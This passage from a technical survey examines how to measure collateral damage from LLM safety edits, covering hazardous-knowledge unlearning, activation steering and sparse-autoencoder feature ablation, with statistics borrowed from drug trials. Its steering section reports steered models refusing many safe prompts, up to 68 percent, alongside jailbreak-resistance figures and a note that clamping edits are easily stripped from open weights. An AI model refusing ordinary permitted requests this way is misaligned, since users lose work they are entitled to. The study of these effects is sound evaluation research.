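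The measure OU@ε doesn't need any retained pictures. It takes pictures of the forgotten class and alters them slightly, by at most ε, to move them toward the boundary with other classes. The standard for each altered picture is the original model's probabilities, with the forgotten class removed and the rest scaled up to add to 1. OU@ε is the average divergence of the unlearned model's probabilities from that standard. For example, if the forgotten class is cat and the original model gives 0.6 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0.1 to truck, the standard is 0.75 for dog and 0.25 for truck. An unlearned model that matches this contributes zero, and one that gives 0.2 to dog and 0.8 to truck contributes 0.70, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

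The measure tests for damage in the right place, but it assumes that a classifier never shown a cat would divide its probability between dog and truck in those proportions. It might not, so a value above zero doesn't necessarily mean damage. The altered pictures are also artificial, so a developer would still need to show that a given value of OU@ε corresponds to mistakes on real pictures.

For language models, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, kept harmless MMLU questions as they were but made the context more related to the hazard. In one test they put hazard-related content inside the question. In two others they put either a WMDP question or a short cue related to biological harm before it.

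| Percent correct | Plain MMLU | Hazard content inside | WMDP question first | Harmful cue first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 56.2 |

A developer who chose among these methods by their MMLU scores would pick RMU-LAT, which does worst on all three other tests. In one example, the RMU model correctly names chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but it answers "This is a saaaa" when a preface about biosecurity comes before the question.

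Ling and colleagues propose RA², which instead pulls each hazardous activation toward nearby activations from ordinary text, so that the later layers receive something they can still process. This seems to help a good deal, though RA² still loses 13.6 points when a WMDP question comes first. Some of that loss may come from distraction, since an unrelated question in front could confuse any model. The right comparison is with the original model on the same prompts. But RA² scores 43.0 with the same kind of distraction, so at least half of RMU's 27-point fall has some other cause.

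Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, used open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. They took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. For instance, a forget-set sentence about mixing two chemicals to make a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They tested four unlearning methods, including the RMU model that Li and colleagues released. They report that unlearned models' answers to 75.2 percent of such questions received the lowest possible grade, although the original models could answer them. That figure is not specific to RMU.

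Ko and colleagues trained another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept the ones whose answers the grader had already judged to be gibberish. The unlearned model failed on 98.7 percent of these questions, but selecting them this way almost guaranteed a high failure rate, so the figure is a poor measure of how common the damage is. The search does show that the failures extend to topics unrelated to the forget set. When the researchers added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new failures appeared elsewhere. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of search to models that also process images.

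An edit can change behavior as well as knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one that represents truthfulness. The model still unlearned the WMDP material, and it scored higher on a test of truthful answers. This side effect is welcome, but another direction could have an unwelcome one, and MMLU is not designed to detect either.

Papers still often compare new unlearning methods by average accuracy. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), a method called UUE gets lower WMDP scores than RMU on two models and slightly higher average accuracy on MMLU. These results can't show whether UUE does less damage to harmless knowledge closely related to the hazardous material. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) makes comparisons fairer by mixing each unlearned model's weights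 with the original's until performance on retained data recovers, then comparing how much each method removed. For hazardous knowledge, the retained data would need to include closely related harmless material, because otherwise the procedure would equalize performance only on more distant topics.

### When the loss is intended

Defenders of RMU can reply that some of this loss is intended, since a model that no longer knows how to engineer a virus will probably know less virology. Thaker and colleagues agree that effective unlearning should lower scores on retain questions that are correlated with the forgotten data.

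The reply can be checked against the share of ability lost in each of the four subjects. It accounts for the whole loss in virology only if RMU was meant to remove about 97 percent of the ability Zephyr could show in that subject. The figure for computer security is 50 percent, which is easier to believe. Li and colleagues don't use this defense. They planned to remove expert-level virology and keep general biology and general computer security, and they concede that RMU "unlearns too much" because it removes introductory material.

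The reply doesn't help at all with the questions about plant pigments. Ling and colleagues call an answer benign if it neither conveys the knowledge to be removed nor helps someone infer or retrieve it. "Chlorophyll" meets that definition regardless of the preface, and so does the correct answer to an MMLU question that lists "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option.

A developer could settle most of the dispute by declaring, before unlearning, which knowledge the model should lose. Reviewers who haven't seen any results would sort the nearby test questions into those the model should fail and those it should still answer. They need a rule for this, and the available rules differ. Ko and colleagues excluded every question whose answer some text in the forget set might support, including harmless questions about what COVID-19 is. This rule favors the developer, because papers on dangerous viruses also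 contain many textbook facts, and the loss of those facts would go uncounted. Under the definition by Ling and colleagues, a loss is acceptable only if someone has designated the knowledge for removal. A reference model never trained on the forget set could provide a further check, since any question it also cannot answer is one the unlearned model should be expected to fail.

Each group of questions would then have its own margin. The margins below are invented. The two nearby subjects count as harmless throughout, as Li and colleagues intended.

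| Questions the model should still answer | Margin | RMU on Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| The 53 more distant MMLU subjects | 2 points | Passes, with a loss of about 0.5 |
| Virology | 5 points | Fails, with a loss certainly above the margin |
| Computer security | 5 points | Fails, with a loss certainly above the margin |
| MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option | 2 points | Fails, with a loss of about 28 |

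If the reviewers marked a third of the virology questions as hazardous, the argument about the other 110 or so would be much narrower, but the test would also be smaller. Certifying a 5-point margin takes 347 questions at 14 percent churn and about twice as many at 28 percent, so the developer would have to write more questions. The first release of WMDP cost over $200,000 for 4,157 questions. At that price, 347 questions would cost about $17,000, and introductory ones should be cheaper.

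## Steering a model and choosing which answers to count

After RMU, every user of the edited model gets the same weights, whereas a developer can change the strength of steering at any time or apply it only to some prompts. Strong steering can also make some answers unreadable. Testers therefore have to decide which answers to count, and that decision can determine whether the model passes.

### Computing and adding a direction

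Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a standard method called contrastive activation addition on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For flattery, Raj used 900 questions, each with a flattering and a plain answer, and recorded the activations at the position of the answer. In symbols, the direction v and the steering are:

v = average over the pairs of (activation with the flattering answer − activation with the plain answer)

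steered activation = original activation + α·v

Here α is the strength, which is negative when the aim is less flattery. The steered model adds the same vector at every token of its answer. Raj also rescaled the vectors for the study's seven behaviors to the same length within each layer, so a given α adds a vector of the same size for every behavior.

The choice of layer matters a lot. Raj tried every layer with α at 1 and −1, then tested a range of strengths at the nine layers around the best one. The most effective layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in three of the models and 17 to 19 of 28 in the fourth. On new questions, steering moved the probability of the targeted answer in the intended direction by an average of 0.124. Random vectors of the same length, used as a control, had almost no effect.

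### The cost of steering toward refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make a small model, Phi-3 Mini, refuse dangerous requests more often. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. They found 52 features that were active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They held each of these at a high value in turn and kept the one that increased refusals most. The main results are for that feature held at 10 and at 12. The last column shows results for a version that steers only when a classifier judges the prompt unsafe.

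| Percent | Unsteered | Safety instruction in the prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Feature at 12, unsafe prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 85.9 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 9.1 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 66.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 65.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 84.7 |

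At the higher setting, the model lost three quarters of its MMLU score above guessing. One might suspect that it was refusing the questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the three benchmarks. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. Strengthening a feature connected with philosophy also lowered the scores, so the damage isn't specific to refusal. (That version of the model wrote that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.)

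Gentler steering reduced the model's abilities much less. Holding two refusal features at 4 cut the success rate of one automated attack from 54 to 13 percent and lowered MMLU by only 3 points. But an ordinary safety instruction lowered MMLU by less than 1 point, and it worked about as well against attacks spread over several turns as holding the feature at 12.

The same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B shows that steering can fail abruptly. When the strength of one refusal feature was raised from 2.5 to 3, the model's score fell from 59.1 to 53.1 percent on MMLU and from 60.7 to 7.1 percent on GSM8K. A developer who measured only MMLU would have seen a 6-point drop and missed that the model could barely solve math word problems anymore.

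### Steering within a declared margin

Raj set a limit on accuracy loss before choosing a steering strength. For each behavior and steering direction, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect while keeping accuracy within a declared margin on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The confidence limit for the loss had to stay inside the margin on all three benchmarks, so this is in effect a non-inferiority test. Raj then froze the setting and repeated the test on new questions, and did not choose another setting if that one failed.

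The four models, seven behaviors and two directions gave 56 cases. With a margin of 1 point, Raj found a usable strength in 24 of them, and only 9 of those passed the second test on all three benchmarks. With a margin of 3 points, 55 cases had a usable strength and 44 passed the second test for accuracy. In 40 of those 44, steering still had a clear effect on the behavior.

The failures at the 1-point margin don't show that steering did damage. With the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions in the second test, the 95 percent interval extends past the margin even when the measured loss is zero, unless churn (the share of answers that switch between right and wrong) is below about 3 percent. Raj acknowledges that the low pass rate may partly reflect this uncertainty. The selection also makes the chosen settings more likely to fail the second test, because looking for the strongest steering that just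 passes favors settings that were lucky on the first set of questions.

The settings chosen at 3 points did worse on GSM8K, a benchmark that played no part in the choice, where accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear loss individually, but each used just 64 questions. At 14 percent churn, the 95 percent interval would extend about 9 points either side of the measured loss, so the other 42 cases are inconclusive. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and stronger steering generally made them worse still. Accuracy probably fell more on GSM8K because a model has to write out several steps while steering disturbs every token, whereas the three protected benchmarks only require it to pick from a few options.

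### Side effects across methods, languages and behaviors

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for bringing a given concept into the answers of two Gemma 2 models. They scored from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared. They also measured eleven side effects, including changes in relevance, fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a tailored written prompt without also causing more damage on average.

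That average can hide a large loss, as the MMLU average did for virology. A method called A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt did. In one test on the smaller model, it lowered fluency by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 2 but relevance by 0.48, so its answers read well but often strayed from the question.

The damage also depended on the language. DiffMean, which adds the difference between two averages much as Raj did, raised concept expression by 0.31 both in English and on average across four other languages, but it reduced fluency by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others. The constancy assumption therefore fails here, and a developer who checks a steered model only in English can't assume that the result holds for someone writing in Korean.

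Steering can change other behaviors as well as abilities. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models. The effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so that steering toward one behavior could strengthen a second even though steering toward the second weakened the first. A retain test built only from knowledge questions would miss these side effects.

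Larger models can tolerate some steering methods fairly well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the most robust of its methods kept Llama-3.3-70B within about 3 MMLU points of the original at every strength tested. Calling the model intact would still require a margin for how much loss is acceptable. A judge also compared the steered model's answers directly with the unsteered model's, which is a good way to notice damage that multiple-choice questions miss.

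### Unreadable answers

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 prompts to a steered model and to the original. The original answers 700 correctly. The steered model gives coherent answers to 800, of which 576 are correct, and writes gibberish for the other 200.

| | Original | Steered | Change | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers only (per-protocol) | 70% of 1,000 | 72% of 800 | Gain of 2 points | −6.2 to 2.2 |
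| All answers (intention-to-treat) | 70% of 1,000 | 57.6% of 1,000 | Loss of 12.4 points | 8.2 to 16.6 |

The intervals treat the two models' answers as independent. With a 5-point margin, the steered model passes on the first line and fails badly on the second.

The two percentages behind the 2-point gain come from different sets of prompts, so they are not a fair comparison even of the coherent answers. Steering may have broken the model mainly on hard prompts. If the original model got only 100 of the 200 prompts that broke the steered model right, it got 600 of the other 800 right, or 75 percent, and the steered model is 3 points worse on the prompts it could still answer. The published averages don't show how many of the 200 the original got right, so the change on the other 800 could be anything from a gain of 9.5 points (if it got all 200 right) to a loss of 15.5 (if it got none right).

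Matching the prompts solves this part of the problem, and Raj did so when testing longer written replies. Raj gave each of four models 24 prompts for each of three behaviors and collected three replies to every prompt, one steered up, one steered down and one unsteered. If any of the three was unfinished after 4,096 tokens, Raj removed the whole set, which left 276 of 288 sets for a language model to grade.

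The twelve dropped prompts are only 4 percent of the total, but all of them involved steered replies by Llama 3.1. The model never finished its reply on seven of 24 refusal prompts when steered toward refusing less, and on five of 24 hallucination prompts when steered toward hallucinating more. A model that fails to stop on 29 percent of refusal prompts is hardly usable at that setting. Raj reports the counts, but the average grades don't reflect these failures.

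The removed replies probably don't overturn the finding about refusal. Over the 89 remaining sets, steering against refusal lowered the average grade from 2.62 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. Even if the grades for all seven missing sets had risen by the full 4 points, the average would still have fallen by about 0.05. A developer who filters answers can always run this kind of worst-case calculation. In the invented example, it would show that 200 missing answers are too many to ignore.

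Yang and colleagues count bad answers instead of discarding them. They score each answer by the harmonic mean of its grades for the concept, relevance and fluency, which is zero if any grade is zero. A steered model therefore can't raise its score by becoming incoherent on difficult prompts. However, they chose each method's strength using the same score and prompts, which they say may make the results somewhat optimistic. Raj's second set of questions avoids this problem.

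### Steering only some of the prompts

A developer can avoid most of the damage by steering only when it seems necessary. In O'Brien and colleagues' conditional version, a separate language model labels each prompt safe or unsafe. Prompts labeled unsafe get the full steering setting of 12, and the original model answers the rest. The model still refused 86 percent of unsafe prompts, while its MMLU score recovered from 36 to 66 percent. Turani and colleagues' method for unlearning invented authors is also conditional.

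When a method acts on only some questions, the questions it leaves alone dilute any loss in accuracy. Suppose it acts on 200 of 10,000 questions, making 70 right answers wrong and correcting 10 wrong ones, for a net loss of 60 right answers.

| | Questions | Loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Questions on which steering fired | 200 | 30 points | 21 to 39 |

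The model passes comfortably overall with a margin of 1 point, even though steering does severe damage whenever it acts. The overall loss matches what users experience only if steering acts on 2 percent of their prompts, as it did in the test. A microbiologist whose questions trigger steering 40 percent of the time would see a loss of 12 points.

When patients in a drug trial switch from their assigned treatment to the other one, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does not want the analysis to ignore the switch, because switching makes the treatments look alike. Conditional steering raises a similar problem because it leaves 98 percent of the questions unsteered, which in effect sends them to the comparator. Unlike switching treatments, though, leaving a question unsteered is part of the method. The overall figure is therefore still a fair description of the conditionally steered model,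 but it isn't evidence that steering itself does little damage to the model's abilities.

The questions that triggered steering are also a much better subgroup to compare than the coherent answers. The classifier uses only the prompt, so the developer can identify the 200 questions before either model answers and compare both models on all of them. A coherence filter, by contrast, selects answers that steering has already affected. Some methods don't divide the prompts this cleanly. A-PSR, for example, adjusts its strength from token to token according to the activations, so it may not leave any group of prompts unsteered.

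The results from O'Brien and colleagues show why a developer should report how often steering fired. Conditional steering lowered MMLU by 2.6 points, while constant steering lowered it by 32.8. If steering does the same damage wherever it fires, it fired on about 8 percent of the MMLU questions. But the conditional scores on all three benchmarks (66.2, 65.7 and 84.7) are also close to those of a model with the autoencoder running and no steering (66.5, 66.3 and 85.7). O'Brien and colleagues write that safe prompts bypass the autoencoder. If so, the 2-point rise in GSM8K is odd, because a classifier should rarely label school mathematics unsafe. Part of the change may come from the autoencoder or from variation between runs. Accuracy on only the questions that triggered steering would help separate these explanations.

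### Reading an answer out of the text

Even when an answer is readable, a program has to extract it from the model's output before it can be scored. When Singh changed this program's rule, one model's score on GSM8K rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent, although its output was identical token for token. This 33-point difference was larger than any effect of compression in the study. It comes from a small exploratory check of one model on one task, so other models may be much less sensitive.

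Rules for extracting a model's answer differ mainly in how strict they are about format. A strict rule might accept a number only after the words "The answer is", while a lenient one takes the last number in the reply. Steering can change how a model phrases its answers, and then whether it seems to have lost any ability can depend on the rule. The strict rule marks a steered model wrong if it works out that 18 eggs are left and stops there. If the model instead writes "The answer is 18" and adds a cheerful remark about having solved the problem in 3 steps, the lenient rule takes 3 as the answer and marks it wrong.

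A strict rule can also hide damage. If it recognizes only 41 percent of the correct answers from each model, the ratio of Singh's two scores, a true loss of 5 points appears as a loss of about 2. Besides choosing the rule in advance, the developer should check it by hand on answers from both models and publish the full replies so others can apply a different rule.

Some tests avoid this step by comparing the probabilities of fixed options. For the multiple-choice tests of behavior, Raj divided the probability of the option that shows the behavior by the combined probability of both options. This always gives a usable score, but it leaves out everything else the model might write. If a badly steered model assigns a probability of 0.002 to the flattering option, 0.001 to the plain one and 0.997 to gibberish, its flattery score is 0.67, which looks reasonable. Raj notes that the replies that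 never ended revealed an instability that two-option tests can't detect.

### The dispute in medicine

Drug trial researchers have argued for decades about whether to count patients who abandon their treatments. These patients make the two groups more alike, so many statisticians have considered per-protocol analysis, which excludes them, the safer choice for non-inferiority trials.

People object to per-protocol analysis because it selects patients by what happened after treatment began. Patients often stop taking a drug because it isn't working or makes them ill, so leaving them out removes many of the failures. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but they may no longer be comparable once those patients are removed.

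Non-inferiority trials of antibiotics allow a direct comparison, because many of them report both analyses. In 164 comparisons from 154 trials published up to 2019, the intention-to-treat analysis had the less favorable confidence limit in 92, or 56 percent. At the median, that limit allowed the new antibiotic's success rate to be 7.5 points lower, against 6.9 in the per-protocol analysis. The two analyses reached the same verdict in 143 comparisons. In 12, only the per-protocol analysis showed non-inferiority, and in 7, only the intention-to-treat analysis did. (The other two had no stated margin.)

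This is good evidence against the belief that per-protocol analysis is reliably stricter. It is weaker evidence that intention-to-treat analysis is reliably stricter, because a split of 12 to 7 could easily arise by chance. Intention-to-treat was stricter more often because its intervals were wider, not because it found larger differences between the drugs. The intervals were wider mainly because the excluded patients had a success rate of only 44 percent, compared with 89 percent for the rest, so including them moved the overall rate closer to 50 percent, where results vary most.

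In the antibiotic trials, the excluded patients did about equally badly in both groups, so including them changed the measured difference very little. With steering, almost all the unreadable answers come from the steered model, because an unsteered model seldom writes gibberish. Counting them as wrong therefore changes the measured loss, by 14.4 points in the invented example. This makes the intention-to-treat analysis usually the stricter one for unreadable answers. For conditional steering, however, it can hide the damage, so neither analysis is a safe default for every test of a steered model.

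### Two estimands for a steered model

Regulators increasingly define an estimand instead of choosing between the two analyses. An intercurrent event is one that happens after treatment starts and affects the result or its meaning, such as a switch to another drug. EMA has no general rule for handling these events and asks researchers to choose a method that fits the question. They can count the result regardless of the event, treat the event itself as a failure, or estimate what the result would have been without it. This approach is the background to EMA's draft advice against using per-protocol sets by default.

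For a steered model, the intercurrent events are answers that are unreadable, unfinished or refused. The two estimands below handle these answers differently, and we apply both to the invented test with 1,000 prompts. We assume that all of the original model's answers are readable.

| | Usable accuracy | Accuracy where both models are readable |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All 1,000 prompts | The prompts on which both models give a readable answer |
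| Treatments | The model steered at a declared layer and strength, and the original with the same settings | The same |
| Variable | Right or wrong on the first attempt within 4,096 tokens, by a declared extraction rule | The same |
| Unreadable, unfinished or refused answers | Count as wrong for either model | Remove the prompt for both models and report the number removed |
| Summary | The original's accuracy minus the steered model's | The same, on the remaining prompts |
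| Result | A loss of 12.4 points | Between a gain of 9.5 points and a loss of 15.5, depending on which prompts remain |

A claim that the steered model is intact should rest on usable accuracy, because a user who receives gibberish has not received an answer. The second estimand, which compares accuracy only where both models' answers are readable, helps explain a loss. If usable accuracy falls by 12.4 points but the models do equally well on those readable answers, steering has probably disrupted the model's writing more than its knowledge, and a lower steering strength might fix it.

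The second estimand covers patients who would have stayed on either drug. Drug researchers can rarely identify this group, because each patient receives only one drug. A developer can find the corresponding prompts by running both models on each prompt. A blinded grader should apply the readability rule to both models' answers before seeing which are correct.

EMA also wants researchers to compare how often intercurrent events occur in each group in every trial, since a difference can itself show that the treatments are not alike. In the example, 200 unreadable answers against none would be enough to doubt the steered model, even without an accuracy score. With conditional steering, the developer should calculate usable accuracy twice, once for all prompts and once for those that trigger steering, and declare a margin for each.

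## Ablating sparse autoencoder features and averaging the loss

O'Brien and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to make a model refuse more often, and other researchers have used the same tool to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They often measure side effects by how much the edit raises the model's average loss, meaning how much worse it predicts ordinary text. This measure needs no questions, answer key or extraction rule, so it avoids the scoring problems that come up with steered models. But the average may hardly change when a model loses an ability that helps it predict only a few texts.

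### Cross-entropy loss and sparse autoencoders

The cross-entropy loss on a token depends on the probability that the model gave to that token before reading it:

loss = −ln P(token, given the text before it)

Testers measure the loss on each token in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave the token a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 nats if it gave the token a probability of 0.05. Testers then average the loss over every token in a text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average, so a rise of 0.1 nats in the average increases perplexity by about 10.5 percent.

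A sparse autoencoder learns to copy the activations at one layer of a finished model. It converts an activation h into its list of features z and rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list:

z = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + b′

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and b′ to reduce the squared difference between h and ĥ, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the k largest features for each token. Each feature's column of D is a direction v in activation space. Many features are active mainly on text with a recognizable theme.

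Switching a feature off means setting it to zero, which subtracts z·v from the activation. Driving it negative means setting it to −c whenever it is active, which subtracts (z + c)·v. If the feature's value z is 4 and c is 20, switching it off subtracts 4v and driving it negative subtracts 24v.

### Removing biology knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two Gemma chat models with about two billion parameters each. They began with a feature of the older model that was active on text about natural selection and adaptation, and tested it on a WMDP question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall when they set the feature between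 −10 and −15, and near −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99. It then answered wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the four options.

The result at zero is a reason for caution about ablation in general. If switching off a part has no effect, that doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, since the rest of the activation may carry enough of it.

Driving a feature to −20 also takes it far outside its normal range. This feature never exceeded 10.9 on the hazardous text and can't be negative in normal use, so the edit might simply disrupt the model whenever biology comes up. Farrell and colleagues tested this by pushing along a randomly chosen feature's direction whenever a selected biology feature was active. In Gemma 2, the newer model, this removed much less knowledge and added more loss than using the selected features' own directions. In the older model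 it worked about as well, which suggests that the biology features there served mainly to detect when the text was about biology.

To choose features for removing more than one topic, they measured how often each feature was active on hazardous biology papers and on WikiText. They discarded any feature active on more than about 1 percent of WikiText tokens and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the biology papers. They then set the activations of the top 10, 20 or 50 features to negative values.

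The autoencoder method lowered Gemma 2's WMDP biology scores about as far as RMU did. Farrell and colleagues found that it did more damage than RMU to answers in four unrelated MMLU subjects but added less loss on 50,000 tokens of web text. A developer who had declared a margin only for loss could have preferred the autoencoder method despite its greater damage to MMLU answers.

The selection rule probably explains much of the disagreement. Ablating a feature that is active on at most 1 percent of ordinary tokens directly disturbs at most 1 percent of them, so the rule almost guarantees that the average loss stays low. But a multiple-choice question may have 100 tokens, and a disturbance at any one of them can affect the answer. If the disturbed tokens were scattered at random at a rate of 1 percent, 63 percent of such questions would contain at least one. The true share is lower because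 activity in real text is clustered, but it is still well above 1 percent.

### Questions the model always gets right

Farrell and colleagues used only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders. This is sensible for the forget set because it helps ensure that there is something to remove, but it doesn't work perfectly. Of the 172 such WMDP questions for the older model, it got 39 right in every order even when it saw only the options. They also found that the longest option is correct in 42 percent of the WMDP biology questions. A model that knew no biology could get that score by always picking the longest option, so the usual target of 25 percent may be too low.

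The same filter makes a poor retain test because it leaves out the questions on which slight damage would show first. Answers that stay the same under every reordering are probably the ones the model is most confident in, and the work on compression found that confident answers are the least likely to change.

The benchmark suite SAEBench builds a margin into its unlearning score, which *AbsTopK* (2025) describes as the best WMDP result among settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 99 percent. Most unlearning studies have not declared a 1-point margin beforehand. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to 305 filtered questions, which are too few to confirm a loss below 1 point. Even if an edited model got all 305 right, the 95 percent interval for its loss would extend to 1.2 points. The paper's method scores 99.34 percent, which is consistent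 with two lost answers, and its interval extends past 2 points. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited other SAEBench scores but left out the unlearning score because it requires chat models.

### Work since 2024

Most later methods intervene only when the input as a whole looks hazardous. Muhamed and colleagues compute the share of tokens in a prompt on which at least one selected feature is active. If that share exceeds a threshold, they push all the selected features to negative values at every token. Otherwise they leave the model unchanged, so an isolated active token in a history question doesn't trigger the intervention. Their method reduced accuracy on the filtered WMDP biology questions to 29.6 percent, compared with 50.0 for RMU and 59.2 for the method of Farrell and colleagues.

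That is a large improvement in removal, but the evidence about side effects is weaker. The retain questions for the biology test came from history, geography, computer science and human aging, so they would not have revealed a loss of harmless virology knowledge. The threshold is the 95th percentile on WikiText, so about one ordinary passage in twenty triggers the edit. As with conditional steering, the developer should report accuracy on those cases separately.

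Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, use the features only as a detector. When the detector fires, their system, ARIA, answers "I don't know". Accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity fell from about 32 percent to 0 in two small models, while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 points in one and 1.4 in the other. These models began at only 36 percent on MMLU. If guessing scores 25 percent, the larger loss is about an eighth of the model's original margin above guessing.

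A score of 0 percent on four-option questions means the system declined to answer them, not that the model lacks the knowledge. ARIA's forget quality on TOFU was 0.0001, against 1 for the never-trained reference model. The weights are unchanged, and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) concedes that anyone with a model's weights can easily remove this kind of edit. The detector, like ECO's, had also picked up an irrelevant cue. One of its features was active on openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set.

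In the latest study, *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) judge unlearning by average loss alone. They weaken the features most specific to each fictional author in the TOFU dataset, then divide the rise in loss on the forget set by the rise on the retain set. When they increased the autoencoder from about 4,000 to 64,000 features, this ratio rose from 3.1 to 6.1 in a one-billion-parameter Llama model but fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0, in the smallest GPT-2.

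Part of the improvement may come from a smaller reconstruction error rather than from more selective forgetting. Hatua and colleagues' formulas compare a model running on the autoencoder's reconstruction with the original model, so the reconstruction error adds to both losses. Farrell and colleagues found that this error alone added 0.89 nats to the loss in Gemma 2. Suppose that weakening the features adds 0.6 nats on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set, a ratio of 6. If the reconstruction adds another 0.3 to both, the ratio falls to 2.25, and if it adds 0.05, the ratio is 4.3. A larger autoencoder with a smaller error would therefore look more selective even if it chose features no better. Hatua and colleagues do have other evidence of better separation, since the overlap between features active on forgotten and retained authors fell from 0.94 to 0.33 in the Llama model. They could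 settle the question by measuring both increases in loss relative to a model that runs on the unaltered reconstruction. They also warn that the information may still be recoverable even when the loss changes.

### How an average dilutes a loss

If a share s of tokens draws on an ability, and an edit raises the loss on those tokens by d, the average loss rises by

rise in average loss = s × d

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on virology and the edit adds 3 nats to the loss on each such token, which makes the right token about 20 times less probable. The average loss rises by only 0.0003 nats and perplexity by 0.03 percent. Both increases would be larger on text with more virology, so the result depends heavily on which text the tester chooses.

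| Text | Share of tokens that depend on virology | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0003 |
| Biology textbooks | 1 in 500 | 0.006 |
| Virology papers | 1 in 20 | 0.15 |
| Only the key words in answers about viruses | All | 3 |

Even in a virology paper, most tokens are words like "of" and "the", or endings that any competent model can predict.

A test that sets a margin on the average loss can be impossible to fail. If virology makes up one in 10,000 tokens of general web text, the loss on those tokens would have to rise by 100 nats to use up a margin of 0.01 nats. A model that guessed evenly among 256,000 possible tokens would have a loss of only 12.5 nats. Wiping out the model's knowledge of virology therefore could not make it fail, so the test has no assay sensitivity for that subject.

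A small sample also makes the average loss noisy. In 50,000 tokens, about five would depend on virology. If the edit also moves the loss on other tokens up or down at random by about 0.1 nats, the standard error of the average is 0.00045, which is larger than the 0.0003 rise. With more text, the developer could detect the rise, but could not tell from the average whether it came from severe damage to virology or a trivial change everywhere.

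Research on compression shows how an average loss can understate damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations of four models to 4 bits. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, while accuracy on trivia questions answered from memory fell by 10 to 23 percent. These percentages measure different things, so comparing them proves little by itself. Better evidence is that the models disproportionately lost rare facts, which count least in an average over ordinary text. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three could recall as one that all three could.

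Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked compressed models to define 429 rare English words. Compressing two models to under 3 bits per weight raised their perplexity by almost the same amount, 44.7 and 47.6 percent, but the first lost 3.6 percent of its definitions and the second lost 43.6 percent. The rise in perplexity showed that both models were damaged, but not what kind of damage they had. Another compressed model no longer recognized "dirge" as an English word, yet wrote fluently of taking "a dirge through Europe".

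Average loss can improve while a model's internal features change. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded Gemma 2's weights to 7 bits. Perplexity fell by 5.6 percent, but 18.7 percent of the active autoencoder features no longer closely followed their old pattern. This doesn't show that the model lost any ability, but it does mean that a developer who chooses features on the full model and then releases a compressed version should repeat the unlearning test on that version.

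### Loss as equivalent compute

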